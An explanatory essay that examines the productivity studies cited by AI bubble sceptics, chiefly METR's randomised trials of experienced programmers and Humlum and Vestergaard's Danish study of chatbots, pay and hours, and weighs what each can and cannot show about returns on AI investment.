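# Productivity studies cited by AI bubble sceptics

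## Why the bubble argument turns to productivity studies

AI bubble sceptics argue that investment in generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar tools, far exceeds the economic value it will return. Corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion in 2024, according to *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026). In *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, a post from about March 2026, the technology writer Ed Zitron put 2026 capital spending by Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $700 billion.

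Sceptics often point to studies of productivity, or output per hour of work, to show that the value is missing. Two are especially well known. In July 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots such as ChatGPT had no effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours.

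These findings bear on the price of a data centre because AI companies can recover their spending only if customers keep buying the tools at prices above the cost of running them. A business will do that only if the tools bring in or save more than they cost. Zitron argues that today's prices are far too low, since by his figures someone with a $20 monthly subscription can use as much as $163 of computing. He imagines a company of 100 engineers, each earning $125,000, that pays for AI by use. At $40 per engineer per day, the bill comes to $1.46 million a year, nearly 12 percent of the payroll. If an engineer's work is worth roughly its salary, the company breaks even when AI makes its engineers about 12 percent more productive. It would come out well ahead if the true gain were 25 percent, but would lose the full $1.46 million if the gain were zero.

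Within days of METR's announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (2025) that coding assistance accounts for much of what people pay for generative AI. He inferred that a failure there would be "a serious blow to generative AI's flagship use case". He stressed, with a capitalised "IF", that this depended on the result being general and replicable, and he repeated METR's warning that less experienced programmers or smaller projects might benefit more.

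Two months later, Rogé Karma's article in The Atlantic, *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025), brought the argument to a general audience. It opened with the METR trial, then turned to the stock market and the data centres. Karma wrote that all the investment rests on the belief that AI will make workers dramatically more productive and so raise corporate profits. Karma conceded that no single experiment settles the question, but treated this one as the best available.

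By February 2026 the evidence cited had widened from programmers to the whole economy. Rogelberg quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Slok supports the bubble argument less firmly than that quotation suggests, since he allowed in the same article that AI might follow a "J-curve", with weak results at first and a surge later.

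Zitron is harder to place. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (2025), he described an industry in which "everybody but NVIDIA and consultancies lose money". But the study he cites at the start of *How To Argue With An AI Booster* is a July 2025 report from MIT NANDA, a research group at MIT, rather than METR's study or the Danish one. He cites it for the claim that 95 percent of organisations get "zero return" from generative AI, which concerns companies' returns and leaves open how fast anyone works. In the 2026 post he argues mainly from AI companies' revenues and costs. Even a well-measured speedup would not satisfy him, since he answers the claim that AI has sped up programmers by asking, "To what end? Is the code better? Did they lay people off?" The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, objects that he doubts so many things at once, from the revenue figures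 to the economic value of any use of AI, that nobody can sort the doubts by plausibility.

The researchers behind the two best-known studies were not trying to support the bubble argument. METR had earlier contributed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards (safety and capability reports), as Willison notes in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR told Marcus that it ran the trial partly to learn how close AI might be to automating the work of research engineers at AI companies, which is closer to a worry about AI moving too fast. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, told The Atlantic that nobody had expected a slowdown. Humlum and Vestergaard were studying how chatbots affect workers' pay, hours and jobs.

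Small productivity gains count against the spending on AI, but large gains would not be enough to justify it. Slok pointed to "fierce competition" among the companies that build AI models, which drives prices down. Customers could therefore become much more productive while the investors who paid for the models earned little. The economist Ryan Cummings, interviewed by Tech Policy Press, accepted that AI revenue is real and still thought a bubble much more likely than not. Timing weakens the sceptics' case, because a trial measures the tools available when it is run, while a data centre has to earn money over years, with whatever tools come next. Zitron rejects any argument that relies on what AI will do in the future, which is a fair way to treat a sales pitch but not a standard investors can follow, since they have to guess about future returns.

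### Four levels of measurement

No study measures every aspect of productivity, so researchers choose a proxy, and the choice matters a good deal to the bubble argument. They can measure the time a task takes or a firm's output, in products or in money. They can also track workers' pay and employment, or use national statistics on aggregate productivity, which is output per hour across a whole economy.

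A gain at one level may never reach the next. Suppose a programmer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI halves that time, saving five hours, or an eighth of the week. The programmer still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code, as the economist Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of the research up to March 2026. If the reviewers can't check more code than before, the firm won't release more software or release it any sooner.

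Even if the reviewers keep up and the firm sells more, the programmer's salary may not rise, because the firm can keep the gain as profit. (Economists use the term wage pass-through for the share of a productivity gain that goes to the worker's pay.) National statistics would barely change even if every firm made such gains. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Americans in computer and mathematical occupations earned $464.8 billion in 2021, roughly 2 percent of GDP. If all of them became 10 percent more productive, GDP would rise by something like 0.2 percent.

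For the bubble argument, a firm's output matters most because firms do most of the paying in the sceptics' examples. METR measured task time, while Humlum and Vestergaard measured pay and employment. Neither result directly shows whether an employer gets enough value from its spending on AI, so anyone who uses them against the investment boom would also need to explain how they bear on that question.

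### The experiments that raised expectations

The studies that sceptics cite made news partly because earlier research had strongly suggested the opposite. In May and June 2022, Peng and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first controlled experiment on AI tools in professional software development. It was a randomised trial, in which chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so that other differences average out. They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, with higher pay for finishing sooner. Forty-five got GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8 percent less time than the 161 minutes the others took.

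The estimate is imprecise because only 35 programmers in each group completed the task and the survey. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21 to 89 percent. There may also be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out, since nobody knows how long the other programmers would have needed. The authors did not examine the quality of the code, and three of the four worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

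In that experiment, Peng and colleagues also collected self-reports, meaning people's own estimates of how much AI helped. The Copilot users estimated an average productivity gain of 35 percent, and so did the control group, who had never used the tool and were guessing after a one-minute demonstration video. The users had apparently learned nothing about the size of Copilot's effect from an hour or so of using it. METR's programmers later misjudged AI's effect too, but they overestimated it.

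In 2023 Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. The participants included marketers, consultants and managers, and each did two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as writing an email about a company reorganisation, according to MIT News. Time per task fell by 40 percent, and the quality of the writing rose by 18 percent, as graded by evaluators who did not know who had used ChatGPT. These are large effects, but the tasks were short, self-contained and chosen by the researchers, whereas a manager writing a real email about a reorganisation also has to think about the reorganisation itself.

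*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied an actual workplace rather than set exercises. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Access to the assistant raised the number of customer issues agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The often-cited 14 percent figure comes from the 2023 version, which covered 5,179 agents and reported a 34 percent gain for novices.

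The agents who got the assistant first were not chosen at random. Without random assignment, researchers commonly use difference-in-differences, which compares how adopters' outcomes changed over time with how non-adopters' outcomes changed. This method removes any fixed gap between the two groups, but it can mislead if adopters' outcomes were already following a different trend, for instance because keen workers who were improving anyway were also the first to try the tool.

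The largest of the early experiments shows how much the method can matter. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three randomised trials of Copilot that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer ran between September 2022 and December 2023, with 4,867 developers in total. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (finished pieces of code submitted for colleagues to review) that a developer completed each week. Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore used the random offer to estimate the effect on developers who took up Copilot because of it, and found a 26.08 percent increase in weekly pull requests.

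The standard error was 10.3 points, which implies a confidence interval from about 6 to 46 percent. Only the Microsoft trial gave a statistically significant result for pull requests on its own. A further trial at Accenture was abandoned when layoffs affected 42 percent of its participants, and including a rough estimate from it lowers the combined gain to 21 percent. When Cui and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to the same three companies, they found a gain of only 6 percent. This simpler method gave a much lower figure than the randomised comparison at Microsoft and a much higher one at Accenture. Humlum and Vestergaard also relied on difference-in-differences, so the discrepancy is a reason for some caution about their result too.

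The four headline numbers are less comparable than they look. Peng and colleagues' 55.8 percent is a reduction in time, equivalent to about 2.3 times as much output per hour, while the 15 and 26 percent figures are increases in output. Pull requests and resolved customer issues are closer to a firm's output than task time is, but neither is revenue. None of the four studies showed that a company earned more than it spent.

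In each experiment, the less experienced or less skilled workers tended to gain the most, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little gain for the best customer-support agents. METR chose to test a very different group, experienced programmers working on large projects they already knew well.

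## A controlled experiment: METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, including scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. In METR's paper on the trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that the average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

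Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any likely to take more than about two hours. The programmer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, METR used a simulated coin toss to decide whether to allow AI on the task. The group completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, mostly in February and March 2025.

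On the AI-allowed tasks, programmers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and a coding agent (an AI system that edits files, runs programs and corrects its own work with little human input), mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These were close to the best models available. On the other tasks, METR banned generative AI, including AI autocomplete. The programmers usually recorded their screens, submitted the finished code for review and made the changes the reviewer requested. They then reported how long they had actively worked on the task before and after the review.

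METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task, which could have tempted them to split tasks up or lower their standards.

The recorded time leaves out the reviewer's own work, so the trial would miss any shift in effort from the person writing the code to the person checking it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found such a shift with coding agents in a study of 718 firms.

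### The measured slowdown and the imagined speedup

METR defined the effect of AI as

S = (mean time with AI allowed ÷ mean time without AI) − 1

so −50 percent would mean that tasks took half as long with AI, and +100 percent that they took twice as long. The raw averages give +34 percent. But by chance the AI-allowed tasks were somewhat harder. Programmers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others.

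To correct for this, METR used a regression, a statistical method that in this case compares tasks with the same forecast:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it did not, F is the forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the unexplained variation. The effect of AI on task time is then e^β − 1, or +19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from +2 to +39 percent. Adjusting the raw averages for the difference in forecasts would alone reduce the 34 percent to about 22 percent. The rest of the reduction probably comes from the logarithms, which keep a few very long tasks from dominating the result. The correction is fair because the forecasts were made before the coin toss, so the toss could not have influenced them.

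Almost nobody saw the slowdown coming. METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them for accuracy. It also asked the programmers, once before they did the tasks and again at the end of the study. Applied to a task that takes two hours without AI, the average answers look like this:

| | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
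| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 143 minutes |

The programmers knew roughly how long they had worked, but they misjudged how long the same task would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe. Someone who spends 143 minutes on a task and thinks AI saved 20 percent of the time is assuming it would otherwise have taken almost three hours.

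The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help most. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest savings, although it did not produce the savings they expected.

After the study, 69 percent of the programmers kept using Cursor. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and one admitted that he "didn't really think about some of the problems". Their continued use complicates the bubble argument, because AI companies can earn money from a tool that people like, whether or not it saves time, though an employer who pays for the tool to save time has more reason to be disappointed.

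### Why count time rather than code

Because the programmers listed their tasks before the coin toss, METR avoided a weakness of studies that count output. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, and a programmer with AI can submit more of them by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Counting lines of code has a similar problem, since programs of very different lengths can do the same thing.

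Counting lines of code would have shown a productivity gain in METR's trial, even though programmers took longer to finish each task when they could use AI. Relative to the forecast size of the task, they wrote 47 percent more code with AI allowed. The difference was not statistically significant, but taken at face value it means they wrote about 24 percent more code per hour.

The trial fixed its tasks in advance, so it doesn't measure the benefit of work that programmers would find worth attempting only with AI.

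### What slowed the programmers down

METR examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about AI. The programmers could have stopped using AI if they had noticed it was slowing them down, but those who believed it was saving them 20 percent of their time had no reason to stop.

The programmers' familiarity with their projects also left AI less room to help. They lost more time on the kinds of task they had often done before. One said of a specialised part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, who was using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time, thought AI had saved him three hours.

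The size and complexity of the projects made the work harder for the AI. Programmers said it made strange changes to unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, for instance that an odd-looking line had to stay so the software would still work with older data.

The fifth factor was unreliability. Programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the code changes Cursor generated, and they often spent time reading, testing or editing a change before rejecting it. One lost at least an hour this way before he discarded everything and wrote the code himself. Even accepted code often needed major changes, according to 56 percent of the programmers.

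After excluding faulty screen recordings, METR had a detailed breakdown of how programmers spent 84 hours of work on 74 tasks. With AI allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9 percent of their time, and waiting for it took about 4 percent. These shares may not hold for longer tasks, because METR labelled the shorter recordings first.

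METR studied too few programmers to reliably separate one factor from another, and it calls this analysis speculative.

### How well the result holds up

The sample of 16 programmers was small. AI slowed down about three-quarters of them, so the average slowdown is not due to just one or two extreme cases. But the confidence interval treats the 246 tasks as separate observations, so it is a poor guide to how a different group of 16 would have done.

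A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, tries to allow for this. It assumes that repeated trials of AI coding tools would vary about as much as repeated trials in medicine or economics do. Under a range of such assumptions, it puts the probability that AI slowed programmers down on average at 66 to 79 percent. Those figures depend heavily on the assumptions, since a single trial cannot show how much repeats would differ. Still, METR's trial is good evidence that these programmers were not getting a large speedup in early 2025, and much weaker evidence that AI slowed programmers in general.

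The data give only weak support to the popular explanation that inexperience with the tools caused the slowdown. Only 44 percent of the programmers had used Cursor before, but METR found that those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest. Excluding each programmer's first eight AI-allowed tasks also made little difference. The one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI. That could mean that the skill takes a long time to learn, that this programmer was unusual, or even that he had got worse at working without AI.

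The programmers reported their own task times, and METR checked these reports against the length of the screen recordings. For the tasks where it had both, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25 percent and the programmers' reports 24 percent. Reporting how long a task took is also much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions, which is the kind of self-report METR found so unreliable.

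Abandoned tasks can't explain much of the slowdown. Programmers might have distorted the comparison by giving up on hard tasks when they were not allowed to use AI, but they failed to finish seven tasks assigned to the no-AI group and six assigned to the AI group. Those who finished everything had a slowdown of 21 percent. METR could not run a similar check on tasks that programmers never put on their lists. Programmers said that the tasks they did list were typical, and METR's own review supported this, though one programmer said that his came "from the small end".

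The programmers also knew they were in an experiment about AI, and several said this sometimes led them to use it too much. METR compared those who reported heavy or experimental use with those who reported using AI as normal, but could not tell whether overuse had affected the results.

METR warned against reading too much into the result. It did not claim that its programmers or projects were typical of software development, let alone of other work, and thought that AI might well greatly speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. It also thought it plausible that better models, or better ways of using existing ones, would soon speed up the same programmers on the same projects. Anyone who cites the trial as proof that AI coding tools have no economic value is ignoring these warnings.

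### The follow-up in late 2025

In August 2025 METR started a second trial to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. By then many programmers were using coding agents that worked more independently, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Some of the new projects were smaller and less mature.

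For the ten returning programmers, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from −38 to +9 percent. For the 47 new ones, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from −15 to +9 percent. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. A blog post, *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), warned that people were nevertheless presenting the follow-up as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost.

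More importantly, METR no longer trusted its data. More programmers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours alone, because it would be so painful if the coin toss ruled out AI.

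Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20 percent. If the programmer leaves out three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only seven tasks. AI cuts their total from 14 hours to 13, so the measured reduction is only 7 percent.

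For this reason, METR thinks the follow-up probably understates how much AI helped. This assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. Their record at judging AI is poor, but the first trial suggested that they had some idea of where it would help more. An outside analysis of the new data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), also suggests this. It estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

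METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. It also became harder to measure how long a task took, because programmers often worked on something else while an agent was running and had trouble deciding which minutes belonged to which task.

METR concluded that AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. The first trial is therefore a poor guide to current tools, and the follow-up does not give a reliable replacement figure.

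### Asking people instead, and comparing two models

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and academics. In the results, published in May, the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for tasks that matter little. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but that the project hardly needs.

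The median respondent also estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At that time, METR's first group of programmers were taking longer with AI but believed it saved them time. The two groups did different work, and value is not the same as speed, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to treat the respondents' estimate with caution.

METR had doubts about the higher estimates. Its employees, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to reply.

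The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If people would really pay that much, it would matter a great deal to the bubble argument, but METR regards the evidence as weak. The question was hypothetical, and METR had an AI model estimate the salaries.

METR wants better measurements mainly to learn how much AI is speeding up AI research, the subject of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In November 2026 it piloted a design in which participants could not choose their tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, which gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable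 5.

The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Since everybody had AI, nobody had a reason to refuse to take part or to hold back tasks. But for the same reason, the 1.8 figure compares two AI models on one task and does not measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

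## Employment records: the Danish study of chatbots, pay and hours

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. METR's study, by comparison, timed 16 programmers on individual tasks. The Danish workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can speed up at least one common task: teaching, journalism, software development, accounting, clerical work, financial advice, law, marketing, human resources, IT support and customer support.

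In late 2023 and late 2024, the researchers drew workplaces at random and invited 115,000 people to answer questions about chatbots. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, matched the answers to monthly tax records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation. The study therefore relies on self-reports for who used chatbots, but not for what happened to their pay. Denmark also suits the research because firms can hire and fire cheaply and most workers in the sample renegotiate their pay every year.

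About 22 percent of those invited in 2024 gave complete answers. To test whether chatbot enthusiasts were more likely to reply, the researchers randomly varied the prize people could win for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes drew in slightly more people, and chatbot use was much the same at every prize level. This suggests that enthusiasts were not much more likely to reply, but it is limited evidence about the large majority who did not take part.

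### Comparing users with non-users

Chatbot users earned about 7 percent more than non-users of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation. But they already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots can't explain the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to test whether the gap had grown since.

Suppose non-users' average pay rises from 100 to 105 and users' pay from 107 to 112.35. Both grow by 5 percent, so the estimated effect is zero, even though users still earn 7 percent more.

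This method assumes that without chatbots, the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether pay grew at the same rate before ChatGPT. In Denmark, the future chatbot users' pay was already growing slightly faster, so Humlum and Vestergaard estimated this earlier trend and subtracted it. The remaining estimated effect was zero, and the confidence interval ruled out effects above 1 percent. Their month-by-month estimates, which lack this correction, ruled out only changes above 2 percent.

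Workers whose careers were about to take off, or to stall, may also have been especially keen to try chatbots, which could distort the main comparison. An employer's policy depends less on any one worker's prospects, so Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with similar workers whose employers did not. Of the encouraged workers, 83 percent used chatbots, compared with 47 percent of the others, but their pay grew no faster. This check is less sensitive than the main comparison. If encouragement led an extra 36 percent of workers to use chatbots and each of them earned 1 percent more as a result, the group's average pay would rise by less than 0.4 percent.

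The May 2025 version used records up to June 2024. It found no effect on earnings, hourly wages or hours, even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour on the days they used them. Total hours and wage bills also did not change at workplaces where more people used chatbots. The estimates for individual occupations were also close to zero but much less precise, and generally ruled out only effects above 6 percent.

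### Why flat pay does not mean flat productivity

Users reported saving an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Average savings ranged from 0.6 percent for teachers whose schools did not encourage chatbots to 6.8 percent for marketing professionals whose employers did.

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked people whether chatbots had affected their earnings, and by how much. About 97 percent reported no effect. Comparing these answers with the reported time savings, the researchers estimated that 3 to 7 percent of the savings passed through to wages, with the higher figure at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The estimate did not use the tax records, which the researchers acknowledged could not have detected a pass-through that small.

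The expected rise in pay is the time savings multiplied by the pass-through rate. The table adds two higher rates for comparison. Balke and Lamadon, whom Humlum and Vestergaard cite, estimated a rate of 26 percent for changes in individual workers' productivity in Sweden. A simple model of a competitive labour market predicts 100 percent for gains that workers make on their own.

| Wage pass-through | Pay rise from a 2.8% time saving | On a salary of $60,000 |
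|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.08% | $50 |
| 7% | 0.20% | $118 |
| 26% | 0.73% | $437 |
| 100% | 2.80% | $1,680 |

The study can rule out only the last of these four. If the pass-through is 3 to 7 percent, chatbots raised pay by about 0.1 to 0.2 percent. That is too small to distinguish from zero in the study's sample because individual earnings vary so much. Cutting the margin of error from 1 percent to 0.2 percent would take roughly 25 times as many respondents, or 625,000 people, but only about 425,000 Danes worked in the 11 occupations in October 2022.

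If 7 percent of a productivity gain passes through to pay, chatbots would have to raise productivity by more than 14 percent to raise pay by 1 percent. So the pay records alone cannot rule out a gain like the 15 percent found among customer-support agents. The main evidence that the typical gain was much smaller is workers' own reports, and such reports proved unreliable in both the METR and the Copilot experiments.

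The pass-through is easily mistaken for a pay rise. The summary of Rowe's *Study: AI Chatbots Have "No Significant Impact" on Hours or Pay* (2025), an article on the news site Tech.co, states that chatbots "boosted pay by 3%-7%", about 36 times what the Danish study implies.

The result for hours has a similar weakness, because a worker who finishes one task early and starts another still records a full day. About 80 percent of those who saved time spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure.

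Humlum and Vestergaard suggest several reasons why pay might not rise with productivity. Workers who adopt a chatbot on their own may struggle to bargain over a gain that their managers have not endorsed, and the time they save may go to less valuable tasks. They may also overestimate how much time they save.

If workers save time while their pay stays flat, the rest of the gain may go to their employers or be lost in low-value work. The researchers could not tell which, because they had company accounts only up to 2022. In May 2025 they concluded that chatbots had had "minimal impact on productivity" as well as on pay and hours, but their records cannot support the claim about productivity.

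### The March 2026 revision

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) retitled the paper *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* and changed much of its argument. They extended the records by six months, to December 2024, and again found no effect on earnings or hours. The average reported time saving was almost the same, at 3.0 percent, but the main text no longer includes an estimate of the pass-through rate.

The new version rules out only effects above 2 percent, while the earlier version ruled out those above 1 percent. The new estimates are less precise, probably because they compare users with a smaller group, non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots, and treat 2023 and 2024 separately. With a time saving of 3 percent, the records exclude only a pass-through above about two-thirds. In the earlier version the limit was about 36 percent.

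The main new finding is that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. By December 2024, users' work in their latest occupation had increased by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users. Subtracting earlier trends reduces the figure to 1.3 percent, though Humlum and Vestergaard think this correction removes part of the real effect. Moves into IT support and office work were the most pronounced. Newcomers to these fields need no formal qualification and can often choose their own tools.

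Chatbot users who switched occupations generally moved into better-paid ones, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Most of those other Danes had not changed occupation, and people often change jobs to earn more, so a comparison with non-users who also switched would be more informative. The researchers acknowledge that chatbots may simply appeal to people who have just started an unfamiliar job.

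The revision gives more prominence to the new tasks that chatbots create. About 17 percent of users had taken on such tasks at workplaces that promoted chatbots, compared with about 8 percent at workplaces that did not. Some of this work, such as connecting a chatbot to a business's other software, may make the business more productive. But 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure that people used AI properly. For example, a teacher who has to check for AI-written homework has more work but does no more teaching than before.

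In 2025 Humlum and Vestergaard presented their results as a challenge to predictions that AI would soon transform the labour market. In 2026 they argued that, as with earlier technologies, the transformation had begun inside workplaces but had not yet reached pay or hours. The extra six months of pay data was not needed for this change of interpretation, since an intermediate version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* already had two years of data and the 2 percent limit but kept the original title and sceptical conclusion. Flat pay is to be expected whether the benefits of reorganising work are still to come or never come. AI bubble sceptics can fairly cite either version as evidence that chatbots had not noticeably raised users' pay by the end of 2024.

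### Limits of the comparison

The study covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, mainly ChatGPT, which about 80 percent of users had tried at work. Its records end before coding agents such as Claude Code came into use, so it provides little evidence about the tools METR tested in its follow-up.

Many users also made little use of chatbots. Anyone who had ever used a chatbot for work counted as a user, and the typical user used one only every third or fourth day. On those days, people spent 5 to 6 percent of their working time using it. The separate estimates for daily users make it less likely that light use alone explains why no large effect on pay appeared, but they come from a smaller group.

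Difference-in-differences also cannot detect an effect that users and non-users share. If chatbots led employers to raise or cut everyone's pay by 3 percent, the estimate would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for signs of such an effect. They found that 99.5 percent of non-users thought chatbots had not affected their earnings, and that the 11 occupations had kept a steady 20 percent share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. A large shared effect therefore seems unlikely up to the end of 2024, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

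Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing occupations according to how much of their work AI could do. Aarhus University's *Research Brief* reports that greater exposure to AI raised wages on average in Denmark, but that wages fell in knowledge-intensive jobs such as accounting and programming. In such a comparison, though, anything else that affected those occupations, such as higher interest rates, can look like an effect of AI.

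### The dispute over young workers

Average pay can stay flat while companies stop hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found signs of this in records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

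The gap has since widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026 on the same measure, according to *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary of their revised paper. Since November 2022, young people's employment had fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been with equal growth (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which does not mean that 19 percent of the jobs disappeared.

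The decline came mainly from reduced hiring, and base pay changed little, so this finding and the Danish result for pay could both be true. If AI caused the decline, that would be evidence against the sceptics' view, because a company saves money when it can do the same work with fewer junior staff.

But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they take education into account, and part of it emerged before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They had adjusted the 13 percent figure for changes in each company's overall hiring, and they now warn that such estimates depend heavily on how they set up the analysis. However, the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies.

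Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but the share of young workers had not fallen any faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Their confidence interval allowed for a drop of at most 0.33 percentage points due to encouragement. Since 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, encouragement could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, of the fall in the overall share, which was about 0.6 points from a starting share of about 8 percent.

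This is a good argument against blaming the whole decline on the employers who promoted chatbots, but it depends on chatbots having had no effect at the other workplaces, where about 40 percent of workers had used them even if their employer took no initiative. It also leaves out companies that stopped hiring because they expected AI to replace junior staff later, a possibility that Humlum and Vestergaard raise.

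In the United States, by contrast, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that companies that had adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22 percent from 2023, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). They identified these companies from job advertisements. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this method reliably shows who uses chatbots, since a company can use them without advertising for AI skills.

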